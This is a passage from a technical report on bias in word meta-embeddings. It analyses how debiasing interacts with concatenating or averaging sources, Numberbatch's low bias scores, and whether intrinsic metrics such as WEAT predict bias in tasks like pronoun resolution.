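Kaneko and Bollegala use no list of gendered words. They assume that dictionary definitions are mostly neutral, and train a small neural network, the encoder E, to turn each word's vector w into a new vector E(w). Training reduces the sum of three losses:

αJ_c + βJ_d + γJ_a

J_c is the error when a decoder reconstructs the original vector from E(w), so minimising it preserves meaning. J_d is the error when a second decoder predicts the average vector of the words in w's definition. J_a penalises any overlap between E(w) and the encoded remainder of w, which is the part of the original vector that the definition doesn't account for. A stereotype absent from the definition belongs to this remainder, so training should weaken it.

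Dictionaries contain stereotypes too. In WordNet, which supplied the definitions, one sense of "homemaker" is "a wife who manages a household", and one sense of "nurse" is "a woman who is the custodian of children". Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that such definitions explain why some words still had a female bias after debiasing.

The results depended on the embedding. Averaged over the paper's three gender tests, the WEAT score of word2vec fell from 1.31 to 1.12, but that of the Common Crawl GloVe vectors rose from 1.17 to 1.37.

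### Why concatenation preserves hard debiasing and averaging does not

Let a₀(w) and b₀(w) be the hard-debiased vectors of a neutral word in sources A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the two gender directions. Hard debiasing ensures that

a₀(w) · g_A = 0 and b₀(w) · g_B = 0

Concatenation joins the gender directions end to end along with the words, and the dot product splits into one part per source:

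[a₀(w), b₀(w)] · [g_A, g_B] = a₀(w) · g_A + b₀(w) · g_B = 0

The word is still neutral, even if a developer gives the sources different weights, because each part is zero separately. Weighting individual dimensions can remove that neutrality, because stretching a space unevenly can change which vectors are perpendicular.

Averaging adds the cross terms, as it does for ordinary similarities. Leaving out the constant factor,

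(a₀(w) + b₀(w)) · (g_A + g_B) = 0 + 0 + a₀(w) · g_B + b₀(w) · g_A

Debiasing source A makes its vectors perpendicular to A's own gender direction, but has no bearing on how they lie relative to B's.

A two-dimensional example shows the worst case for averaging. The gender direction is (1, 0) in source A and (0, 1) in source B. A neutral word is perpendicular to the gender direction, so it can be (0, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B. The word vectors and the gender directions both add up to (1, 1), so the average places the word along the gender direction even though it was neutral in both sources. If "he" is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and "she" is the negative of each, averaging raises the word's association score with male terms from 0 in both sources to 2, the largest possible value, while concatenation leaves it at 0.

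Real embeddings have far more dimensions. If two unrelated spaces have 300 each, the cosine between an averaged neutral word and the summed gender direction would typically be about 0.03 in absolute value. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average of 0.08 for 327 occupations in word2vec before debiasing. Averaging could therefore bring back a gender bias about 40% as large as the original.

This new lean would point towards "he" or "she" by chance, but words with similar vectors would tend to lean the same way because their cross terms are also similar. For example, hard debiasing leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" close together, so averaging would tend to make both lean in the same direction. This could produce a sizeable WEAT effect in either direction, and Kaneko and colleagues count both directions as bias.

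The problem disappears if one aligns the gender directions before averaging. Let R be a rotation or reflection that turns g_B into g_A. Since R preserves dot products,

(a₀(w) + R b₀(w)) · g_A = a₀(w) · g_A + b₀(w) · g_B = 0

In the example, swapping the two coordinates of source B matches its gender direction to source A's. B's gender direction becomes (1, 0) and the word becomes (0, 1), so the sum is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the gender direction. An alignment fitted to the whole vocabulary would match the gender directions only roughly, leaving the word with a small component along the gender direction. Hard debiasing the averaged vectors, using a gender direction computed from them, removes the gender component without any alignment.

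Debiasing before or after combining removes only the bias along the chosen direction. A concatenation of hard-debiased source embeddings still contains all the clusters of stereotyped words found in those sources.

### Debiasing before, after and on both sides

In the following table, the single-source scores are means over the four sources, and the meta-embedding scores are means over the five combining methods.

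| Debiasing method | Embeddings tested | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single sources | 1.22 | 0.52 | 15.6% |
| None | Meta-embeddings | 1.35 | 0.54 | 18.5% |
| Hard | Single sources | 0.93 | 0.45 | 7.7% |
| Hard | Debiased before combining | 0.93 | 0.48 | 9.7% |
| Hard | Debiased after combining | 0.84 | 0.50 | 9.2% |
| Hard | Debiased before and after | 0.86 | 0.40 | 9.1% |
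| Null-space | Single sources | 0.91 | 0.43 | 12.2% |
| Null-space | Debiased before combining | 0.95 | 0.49 | 13.2% |
| Null-space | Debiased after combining | 0.91 | 0.48 | 12.5% |
| Null-space | Debiased before and after | 0.86 | 0.37 | 12.2% |
| Dictionary | Single sources | 0.97 | 0.51 | 12.9% |
| Dictionary | Debiased before combining | 1.01 | 0.50 | 14.2% |
| Dictionary | Debiased after combining | 0.97 | 0.51 | 13.8% |
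| Dictionary | Debiased before and after | 0.89 | 0.44 | 14.1% |

All the debiased meta-embeddings score lower on average than the untreated ones. Still, combining debiased sources raised seven of the nine average scores above those of the sources. The WEAT score for hard debiasing stayed at 0.93, and the WAT score for dictionary debiasing fell by 0.01. The increases on WEAT are at most 0.04, compared with 0.13 for untreated sources.

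Kaneko and colleagues also plotted SemBias scores for each combining method and reported that concatenation usually gave the least biased result. The proof gives reason to expect this for hard debiasing, but it doesn't cover the other two debiasing methods.

Debiasing both before and after combining gave the lowest average in seven of nine cases. Kaneko and colleagues mention one exception, hard debiasing on WEAT, where debiasing only afterwards scored 0.84 and debiasing at both stages scored 0.86. Their results also contain a second exception, the dictionary method on SemBias, where the scores were 13.8% and 14.1% respectively. In five of the 45 individual results behind the averages, debiasing at both stages did worse than debiasing at only one of them.

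Some of these gaps are tiny. If SemBias has 440 items here, 9.1% and 9.2% differ by less than one item. The main evidence for debiasing both before and after combining comes from WAT, where doing both beat the better single treatment by 0.06 to 0.11. Accuracy did not suffer much. SimLex averages were between 44.1 and 46.3 with both treatments, compared with 44.1 for untreated sources.

It is less clear that combining contributes to the improvement, because the embeddings debiased both before and after combining were debiased twice, while the single sources in the table were debiased only once. Repeating the null-space method removes more directions, and repeating the dictionary method adds another encoder, so either might also lower the scores of a single source. A fair comparison would debias the single sources twice.

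Repeating hard debiasing should have little effect on a single source, because the gender component is already zero. The same applies to a concatenation of hard-debiased sources if the method equalised the pairs that define the gender direction. Those pairs then differ only along the two original gender directions, and neutral words have no component along either. So when hard debiasing was repeated after combining, the fall in WAT from 0.48 to 0.40 probably came mostly from the other four combining methods.

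On SemBias, no treated meta-embedding had a lower average than the debiased sources. The best result was a tie at 12.2%, when both used null-space projection. The combined score counts errors as well as stereotypes, so the increases could mean that combining the embeddings brought stereotypes back or that it made the definitional pairs harder to distinguish.

The null-space scores on WEAT are also surprisingly high. Ravfogel and colleagues ran three similar gender tests on GloVe after their projection and found no significant association (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). With eight words per group, an effect size of 0.91 would normally be significant. Differences in the sources and word lists may account for this. Kaneko and colleagues also average absolute values, so a reversed bias raises the score as much as one in the usual direction.

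### Combining differently debiased versions of one source

Kaneko and colleagues also tried combining embeddings as a way to reduce bias. They took one source, debiased it separately with each of the three methods, and combined the three versions. This time the average scores fell in all twelve comparisons:

| Source | WEAT, mean of versions | WEAT, combined | WAT, mean of versions | WAT, combined | SemBias, mean of versions | SemBias, combined |
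|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| GloVe | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| fastText, Common Crawl | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 13.4% | 12.1% |

Only four of the 60 results were worse than those of the debiased versions. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the methods compensate for one another's weaknesses.

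The baseline differs between this table and the previous one, though. The means of the versions in this table and the single-source scores in the previous one should summarise the same twelve embeddings (four sources, each debiased in three ways). But the overall WEAT mean is 1.04 in this table and 0.94 in the previous one, the WAT means are 0.49 and 0.46, and the SemBias means are 12.4% and 10.9%. The combined versions average 0.93, 0.40 and 10.5%. Compared with the previous table's means, the improvement on WEAT almost disappears and the other two shrink.

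The baseline also matters for anyone choosing a debiasing method. In the earlier figures, null-space projection alone averages 0.91 on WEAT, slightly better than the combination of all three methods. Hard debiasing alone averages 7.7% on SemBias, clearly better than the combination's 10.5%. The combination beats the best single method only on WAT, by 0.40 to 0.43. So the experiment supports combining over picking a debiasing method at random, but not over picking the best method for a given test.

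### Why the scores fell

Concatenating unit-length embeddings that share a bias gives an effect size at least as large as the spread-weighted mean of their effect sizes. Differently debiased versions may not meet the conditions for this rule, so the falls in effect size do not necessarily contradict it.

The most likely reason for the WEAT result is that the versions are biased in opposite directions. Hard debiasing can overshoot and reverse a bias. On another set of GloVe vectors, Kaneko and Bollegala found that it moved the effect size for mathematics and arts from 0.49 to −0.40, and for science and arts from 1.22 to −0.11. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) reports a similar reversal for science and arts in GloVe, from 1.34 to between −0.45 and −0.51. The dictionary method left both of Kaneko and Bollegala's effects positive, at 0.35 and 1.05.

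Suppose we concatenate the hard-debiased and dictionary-debiased versions, and their association scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5. On the mathematics test, the versions' effect sizes of −0.40 and 0.35 nearly cancel, so the absolute effect size is 0.03 after combining, compared with a mean of 0.38 before. On the science test, it falls from 0.58 to 0.54. If the names test didn't change, the mean across the three tests would fall by 0.13. The reported fall for GloVe is 0.11, though that result used three versions, different vectors and five combining methods. Reversed biases may also explain why combining debiased sources raised WEAT so little.

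Unequal spreads could also lower the result if the version with the widest spread had the smallest effect size. That seems unlikely here. The dictionary method doesn't remove any direction outright, so its version probably keeps the widest spread, and that version has the highest average WEAT score of the three.

The vectors also differ in length. Hard-debiased vectors have length 1, null-space projection shortens the originals by varying amounts, and the dictionary encoder produces 300 numbers between −1 and 1, which allows lengths of up to about 17. Without rescaling, the version with the longest vectors would dominate a concatenation, and the concatenation's score could then fall below the mean of the three versions' scores.

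Unequal lengths or spreads can't easily explain GloVe's fall on WAT from 0.52 to 0.32. If none of the three versions scored above untreated GloVe's 0.58, the lowest must have scored at least about 0.40 for their mean to be 0.52. A concatenation that gives each version a fixed weight can't have a lower correlation than the lowest-scoring version. So unless vector lengths that vary from word to word lowered the concatenation's score, at least one of the other combining methods must have scored well below 0.40.

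When only one of two debiasing methods misses a bias, averaging their outputs might reduce that bias below its mean level in the two versions. Hard debiasing and null-space projection both keep the coordinates of the original embedding, so their outputs are already aligned. Suppose null-space projection removes a direction that hard debiasing keeps, and the two versions are otherwise the same. Averaging halves every word's component along that direction. A dot product multiplies two such components, so the direction contributes a quarter of what it did originally, whereas the mean of the two versions' contributions would be half. Averaging doesn't affect meaning that both versions keep. This explanation doesn't apply to the dictionary version, because its encoder creates new coordinates.

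### Whether the removed bias is recoverable

These experiments did not test whether a classifier could still predict gender from the meta-embeddings after debiasing, and no later study seems to have done so as of December 2026. Evidence from single embeddings suggests that a nonlinear classifier often could. After null-space projection, a small neural network still predicted gender from GloVe embeddings with 85.0% accuracy.

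Newer methods are designed to block nonlinear classifiers as well. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that gives male-biased, female-biased and neutral words nearly the same distribution. On GloVe, it reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 51.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The projection kept 125 dimensions, and the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

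Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that linear methods prevent only linear classifiers from recovering an attribute, and that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete removal. They prove that their method would remove an attribute completely under idealised conditions, which training on real data may not meet. They test it on representations from language models. Neither they nor Saillenfest and Lemberger combine several debiased embeddings.

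Combining sources could reintroduce bias even if it had been completely removed from each one. Suppose source A gives a value of 1 to half of the male-stereotyped words and half of the female-stereotyped words, and −1 to the rest. Source B gives male-stereotyped words the same values as A, and female-stereotyped words the opposite values. Neither source alone contains any information about gender, but in the concatenation, a nonlinear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the values match.

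Protection against linear classifiers is more likely to survive combining. Saillenfest and Lemberger cite a condition for it from earlier work, namely that the average vector is the same for every class, such as male-biased and female-biased words. If this holds in both sources for the same labelled words, it also holds after concatenating or averaging them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But Ravfogel and colleagues take their labels from the embedding being debiased, so two sources may label some words differently. The protection would then not carry over exactly.

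## Low bias scores in the meta-embedding ConceptNet Numberbatch

ConceptNet Numberbatch is a publicly available meta-embedding that its developers have debiased during construction since April 2017. On several tests of ethnic, religious and gender bias, it scores far below word2vec and GloVe, two of the sources it combines. Kaneko and colleagues found the opposite for most combinations that had not been debiased.

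Numberbatch's developers combine embeddings, adjust the vectors to fit a graph of facts about words, and debias them. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of each step separately, so the low scores don't show that combining embeddings reduces bias. The worked examples and estimates below are this report's own.

### How Numberbatch is built

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links, such as "a net is used for catching fish". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a version with over 21 million links, most from Wiktionary and others from crowd-sourced statements and games.

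The developers first adjust each source embedding to this graph, a process called retrofitting. It looks for a new vector r(w) for each word that stays close to the original vector a(w) and also close to the vectors of the word's neighbours in the graph:

minimise Σ over words w of [α_w ‖r(w) − a(w)‖² + Σ β_wv ‖r(w) − r(v)‖²]

The inner sum runs over the neighbours v of w. The factor α_w sets how strongly w is tied to its original vector, and β_wv is the strength of the link between w and v. If a word is in the graph but not in the source, α_w is 0 and its position comes entirely from its neighbours.

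Retrofitting alone could weaken a bias. Suppose two nationality words lie at −0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from negative to positive sentiment, and the graph links them. With α and β equal to 1 and the link counted once, they move to −0.2 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. A link between a nationality and an insult would strengthen a bias. The graph contained some harmful statements from disruptive or confused contributors, which a 2017 update to ConceptNet filtered out.

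To merge the retrofitted sources, Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017, *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*) choose a common vocabulary of about 2 million terms, fill in zeros where a source has no vector, concatenate the vectors and reduce them to 300 dimensions with singular value decomposition. They also shrink the strongest dimensions relative to the weaker ones, because patterns that occur in several sources are partly redundant. In a plain concatenation, a pattern that two sources share equally contributes twice as much to the dot products as an equally strong pattern in only one source. The shrinking reduces this ratio to 1.4. It affects shared stereotypes as well as shared meaning, so it could raise or lower an association score.

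Version 17.04 added the debiasing step. According to ConceptNet's release post for that version, the developers adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing for gender. They had no crowd-sourced ratings of which ethnic and religious distinctions are inappropriate, so they removed correlations between words for ethnic and religious groups and words for positive and negative sentiment. Debiasing reduced accuracy on word-similarity benchmarks by about 1%, according to the post. Later versions also include vectors trained on film and television subtitles.

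### Sentiment towards nationalities and religions

Sweeney and Najafian tested Numberbatch along with GloVe and word2vec when they introduced RNSB, which measures how unequally a sentiment classifier treats terms for different groups:

| RNSB | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Numberbatch scores lower than the less biased of these two sources, by a factor of 19 for nationalities and 3.5 for religions. When RNSB is small, it is roughly half the square of the relative spread of the probabilities, so a score of 0.0102 for nationalities means that the classifier's probabilities typically differ from their average by about 14%. For religions, they typically differ by about 24%.

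Part of the gap could come from how RNSB works. It depends on the ratios between the groups' probabilities of being classified as negative, and the same difference in log-odds produces a larger ratio when the probabilities are small. If a classifier gives three nationalities log-odds of −4, −3 and −2 of being negative, the RNSB is 0.24. If another classifier gives them −1, 0 and 1, the differences in log-odds are the same, but the RNSB is only 0.07. Sweeney and Najafian report the groups' shares of the total and not the probabilities themselves, so their results don't show whether the embeddings differ in this way.

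Numberbatch's low bias has been attributed to its mixture of curated sources, but the release post cited for this explanation is the one that announced Numberbatch's debiasing step.

### Speer's test with first names

Robyn Speer, one of Numberbatch's developers, ran a similar comparison in July 2017 in ConceptNet's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer trained a simple classifier on the same list of positive and negative words that Sweeney and Najafian later used, then scored sentences by averaging the scores of their words. With GloVe vectors, "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04 and "Let's go get Mexican food" scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

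To measure the problem, Speer scored 160 first names in four groups: names typical of white Americans, Black Americans, Hispanic people, and Arabs or Muslims. (GloVe had vectors for 153 of them.) The F-value compares the variation in sentiment between the groups with the variation within them, so a lower value means less bias:

| | Accuracy on held-out sentiment words | F-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
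| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.04 | 0.0000001 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.57 | 0.000000007 |
| Numberbatch 17.04b | 97.5% | 3.81 | 0.012 |

With GloVe, the group a name belongs to accounts for 21% of the variation in sentiment. Assuming the other two embeddings had vectors for about as many names, the figures are 24% for word2vec and 7% for Numberbatch. Some bias therefore remained after debiasing, as Speer points out.

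This test avoids the problem with small probabilities because it uses log-odds, and multiplying them all by a constant wouldn't change the F-value. The higher accuracy also makes it unlikely that Numberbatch scored low because its vectors had lost information about sentiment. Averaging out disagreements between sources can't explain the fall either, since it would reduce the variation within the groups, which would raise the F-value.

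The comparison has two weaknesses. The test uses the smaller Common Crawl version of GloVe, whereas Numberbatch incorporates the larger one, so word2vec is the only embedding in the test that Numberbatch actually combines. Speer's team also checked for bias with the same kind of name data while building Numberbatch, which makes the test less independent than Sweeney and Najafian's.

Luminoso, the company behind Numberbatch, later published a more cautious account by the tutorial's author, who had worried about giving the tutorial "too much of a satisfying conclusion". The account describes the term "de-biasing" as somewhat overpromising, because prejudice can still enter a system at other stages.

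### Rankings on more tests

In *WEFE* (2020), Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez ranked seven public embeddings with four bias measures, using 25 sets of word lists about gender, ethnicity and religion. Numberbatch, in version 19.08, came first overall on the WEAT effect size and second on the other three measures. It also came first on a general benchmark of embedding quality. These are the average effect sizes and RNSB scores for five of the seven:

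| | Effect size: gender | Ethnicity | Religion | RNSB: gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numberbatch | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| word2vec | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| word2vec, hard-debiased for gender | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| fastText | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

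Numberbatch scores lower than word2vec in every column, but the gap in WEAT effect size is large only for gender. The gap is 0.05 for ethnicity and 0.08 for religion. Hard-debiased word2vec has an even lower gender effect size, and it uses no knowledge graph or merging, so the gender result gives no reason to attribute Numberbatch's lower score to merging.

The low RNSB scores are even harder to attribute to Numberbatch's construction, because plain fastText ties with Numberbatch on gender and scores lower on religion. Plain fastText is a single embedding that has been neither debiased nor adjusted to a graph.

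Hard debiasing for gender also cut word2vec's RNSB by more than half for ethnicity and by almost half for religion, while the corresponding effect sizes stayed at 0.19. Vector length may be the reason. Sweeney and Najafian's classifier penalizes large coefficients. If all the vectors were half as long, the coefficients would have to double to give the same predictions, and the penalty would be four times as large. Training would then settle on coefficients smaller than the doubled ones, which would keep the probabilities closer to 0.5 and lower the RNSB. Hard debiasing rescales the vectors of neutral words to length 1, so it could have this effect if the original vectors were longer than 1. The rescaling wouldn't change the effect sizes, because they are based on cosines, which don't depend on vector length.

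The same could be true of Numberbatch if its vectors are shorter than those of its sources. Rescaling the embeddings to a common length before training would be a simple check, but Sweeney and Najafian don't mention doing so.

### Separating the graph, the merging and the debiasing

There is good reason to suspect that Numberbatch's bias scores are low in large part because of its debiasing step. For ethnicity and religion, the step removes correlations between group words and sentiment words, and RNSB and Speer's test measure these same correlations. For gender, the release post plots words by their association with male and female words before and after the step. The combined vectors still had inappropriate gender associations before debiasing, so neither retrofitting nor merging had removed them. These associations were close to zero after debiasing.

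The plots don't show whether the combined vectors were more or less biased than the sources before debiasing. Debiasing also sets the unwanted gender component of these words to zero, which partly guarantees a near-zero result. The project therefore also tests 38 stereotyped pairs, such as "nanny" and "chauffeur", that it did not use for debiasing. Its tests for ethnicity and religion are less strict, because ConceptNet's published code uses new stereotype words but takes its long lists of ethnicities and beliefs from the debiasing program.

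To separate the effects of the three steps, one would build Numberbatch with all eight combinations of them switched on or off and run the same tests on each version. With merging off, each source would go through the remaining steps alone. Comparing those results with the merged version that uses the same remaining steps would show the effect of merging. The most useful comparison for the question of inherited bias is between word2vec and GloVe on their own and a merged version with neither the graph nor debiasing.

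The cause of the low F-value could be partially tested with existing embeddings. ConceptNet lists downloads of versions 16.09 and 17.02, which predate the debiasing step, as well as 17.04b. If 17.02 scored close to word2vec and GloVe on Speer's test, that would suggest debiasing is the main cause. If it scored close to 17.04b, the graph or the merging would be the more likely cause. The versions may differ in other ways, so rebuilding one version with and without debiasing would isolate its effect better. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published bias test of either early version.

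Researchers don't seem to have tested how well a classifier can recover gender or ethnicity from Numberbatch. Its gender debiasing is based on a method that leaves stereotyped words clustered together when applied to single embeddings, so low association scores are weak evidence that the information is gone.

### The mislabelled file

A bug in version 17.04 could have produced low bias scores by accident. According to ConceptNet's *Bugfix*, the English-only file attached the vectors to the wrong words, which made the data meaningless. The multilingual file was correct, and version 17.04b fixed the English one.

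With the faulty file, "Mexican" and "Scottish" would each have the vector of some unrelated word, and a sentiment classifier could learn only accidental patterns. For about 6,600 labelled words and 300 dimensions, these patterns would produce an RNSB of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, or less with a strong penalty on large coefficients. Sweeney and Najafian's scores of 0.0102 and 0.0291 are about this size, so the scores alone can't rule out the fault. The classifier's accuracy on held-out words could rule it out, but Sweeney and Najafian don't report it.

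There is no evidence that they used the faulty file. Their paper cites the April 2017 release post without naming a version or file. They must have used a version earlier than 19.08, because the announcement of that release already mentions their results. The corrected file was available by July 2017, two years before their paper came out, so they more likely used a sound one.

The mislabelled file does not affect the other two studies. Speer used version 17.04b, and the classifier could not have reached 97.5% accuracy with scrambled labels. Badilla and colleagues used version 19.08. Both studies found less bias in Numberbatch than in word2vec, so the file can't account for the low scores in general.

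## Bias in tasks that use combined embeddings, including contextual ones

A downstream test measures how a system that uses word vectors treats different groups of people. Kaneko and colleagues ran one task on their meta-embeddings, in which a small neural network trained on news text labelled parts of speech. They measured its accuracy but did not compare sentences about women with sentences about men. Their results therefore show that meta-embeddings score higher on bias tests of the vectors themselves, but do not show that any system using them treats anyone worse.

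Two other studies come closer. One added a second kind of embedding to a system that works out what pronouns refer to, and the other used Numberbatch to recognise people's names. Neither compared a combined embedding with each of its source embeddings. The worked examples below and the estimates about missing names are this report's own.

### Three downstream tests

Pronoun resolution means deciding which earlier word a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. It uses US labour statistics to classify each occupation as stereotypically male or female. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. Changing "he" to "she" goes against the stereotype but doesn't change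 the correct answer.

The test compares a system's F1 score on sentences that follow stereotypes with its score on sentences that go against them. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that it finds). In half of the templates, a system can find the answer only from the sentence's meaning. In the other half, grammar helps too. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can't refer to the secretary.

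A neural pronoun resolver scored 76.0 on the meaning-only sentences that follow stereotypes and 49.4 on those that defy them, a gap of 26.6 points. When grammar helped, the gap was 13.5 points. These gaps reflect the whole system, not just its embedding. An older resolver built from hand-written rules, which doesn't use word embeddings, had a larger gap of 39.2 points on the meaning-only sentences. Resolvers are also trained on unbalanced text, in which over 80% of the entities referred to with gendered pronouns are male.

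To see how much the embedding contributes, Zhao and colleagues replaced the neural resolver's GloVe vectors with debiased ones. With people's names anonymised in the training text in both cases, the gap on meaning-only sentences fell from 21.3 to 7.9 points, and average accuracy on them hardly changed. This is good evidence that biased vectors can cause biased decisions. The size of the effect is less certain, because the debiasing method came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had applied it to word2vec. If the replacement vectors came from word2vec, the swap changed the embedding's method and training text as well as its bias.

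The neural resolver already used a meta-embedding. *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as a concatenation of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and 50-dimensional vectors from an older embedding, both scaled to length 1. A word's association score in this input is therefore the mean of its scores in the two sources. But the network can learn to rely on either part, so the mean doesn't limit the gap in its decisions. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when Lee and colleagues removed GloVe and by 0.8 when they removed the older vectors. They did not measure gender bias, and WinoBias did not yet exist.

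De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations for *Bias in Bios*, a study of occupation prediction. A classifier predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. The gender gap for surgeons, for example, is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons (their true positive rate) minus the same share for male surgeons.

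Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and a recruiter's software identifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men as surgeons. It finds 120 women and 640 men, so women make up 20% of the surgeons but only 16% of those it finds.

One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers averaged the fastText vectors of the words in each biography. Its gap in favour of women correlated at 0.86 with the percentage of women in the occupation. Removing first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" lowered the correlation to 0.71, so the classifier was also using less obvious signs of gender. A classifier with no embedding, which used only lists of the words present, had nearly the same correlations (0.85 and 0.74). Much of the bias must therefore come from the biographies, and a comparison of embeddings would have to use the same biographies and classifier.

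*What's in a Name?* (2019) summarises the gaps for all occupations as their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 in two occupations would cancel in a plain average, but their root mean square is 0.1. This measure also includes gaps due to chance, for instance in an occupation with very few women, so small differences between embeddings need error bars.

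The third task is named-entity recognition, in which a system marks words that name people, places or organisations. Researchers insert different first names into the same sentences and compare how often the system recognises each as a person's name. If it misses names common in one group, people from that group may be left out of search results or databases that rely on it.

### Whether bias scores predict task bias

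Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether an embedding's WEAT score predicts the bias of a system that uses it. They used two methods to make many embeddings meant to differ in bias but in little else.

The first way was to delete sentences from the training text. They deleted some that follow a stereotype, such as one about a female housekeeper, to reduce bias, or some that defy a stereotype to increase it. They removed less than 5% of the text, to keep its size about the same.

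The second way changes the finished vectors with the Attract-Repel algorithm, which moves chosen pairs of words together or apart. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase bias it does the opposite. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided hard debiasing because it leaves clusters of stereotyped words in place, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing a system's behaviour.

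They applied both procedures to word2vec and fastText vectors and tested the results on three tasks: pronoun resolution in English, and hate speech detection in English and in Spanish tweets. For hate speech, they measured bias as the difference in precision or recall between tweets that target different groups.

No correlation held across all tasks and conditions. In pronoun resolution, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the WinoBias gaps for word2vec, but no significant one for fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship. For recall, a positive correlation among the embeddings altered with Attract-Repel and a negative one among those trained on altered text cancelled each other out. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed an overall positive correlation, and some correlations were negative.

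Results with the unaltered embeddings in English hate speech detection show why the effect of combining sources would be hard to predict. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets that target men than for those that target women, but with word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. Joining the two might cancel the gap, or the detector might learn to depend mainly on one of them.

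Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of test had measured different biases. WEAT's standard gender lists cover career, family, mathematics, science and arts words, while WinoBias concerns occupations such as "secretary". They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and measured WEAT both with its standard lists and with words taken from each task. The table gives the range of correlations across both embedding methods and all the measures of the task gap:

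| Task | WEAT with the task's own words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

When the words matched, WEAT predicted the WinoBias gap very well. RNSB, which uses a classifier, did less well on the same words (0.56 to 0.67). Matching the words barely improved predictions for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the task depends on more than the positions of individual words in the embedding space, whereas WinoBias tests almost directly which occupation goes with which pronoun.

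The high correlations were measured under favourable conditions. Katô and Miyao also used the task's words, plus similar ones, to alter the embeddings, so a single change moved both the WEAT score and the WinoBias gap. A meta-embedding differs from its sources in many other ways, and the differences are usually smaller. A low WEAT score also doesn't guarantee a small gap. An embedding with a score of 0 still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, or 10 points on the scale used above.

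The 2022 experiment used WEAT's standard gender tests, so we can infer very little from the averaged vectors' higher score about what a pronoun resolver would do with them.

### Recent evidence from language models

In language models too, how well a bias measure correlates with task measures can depend on the data used to compute it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a bias measure that had correlated strongly with several task measures when computed on the task's own data. When computed on WinoBias instead, it had almost no correlation with them (r² = 0.025).

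*Bias after Prompting* (2025) avoids a mismatch between measures by using the same ones for a pretrained model and for the tasks people prompt it to do, and finds that bias can transfer from the model to the tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some studies find little or no correlation between bias in the model and bias in the task when developers train the model further for that task, while others find stronger links when developers only prompt it.

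Two papers from 2026 cast more doubt on intrinsic scores, which researchers compute without running the task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds what its title states, and notes that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers one reason. Bias tests usually compare texts that differ clearly in their signs of group membership, but these signs are weaker in ordinary text. The paper reports detection scores (0.5 is chance) of 1.0 on the artificial comparisons but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

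None of these results concerns meta-embeddings, and language models differ from word embeddings in many ways. But together with Katô and Miyao's findings, these results suggest that a bias score is most informative when it uses the same words and kind of text as the task.

### Adding ELMo to a pronoun resolver

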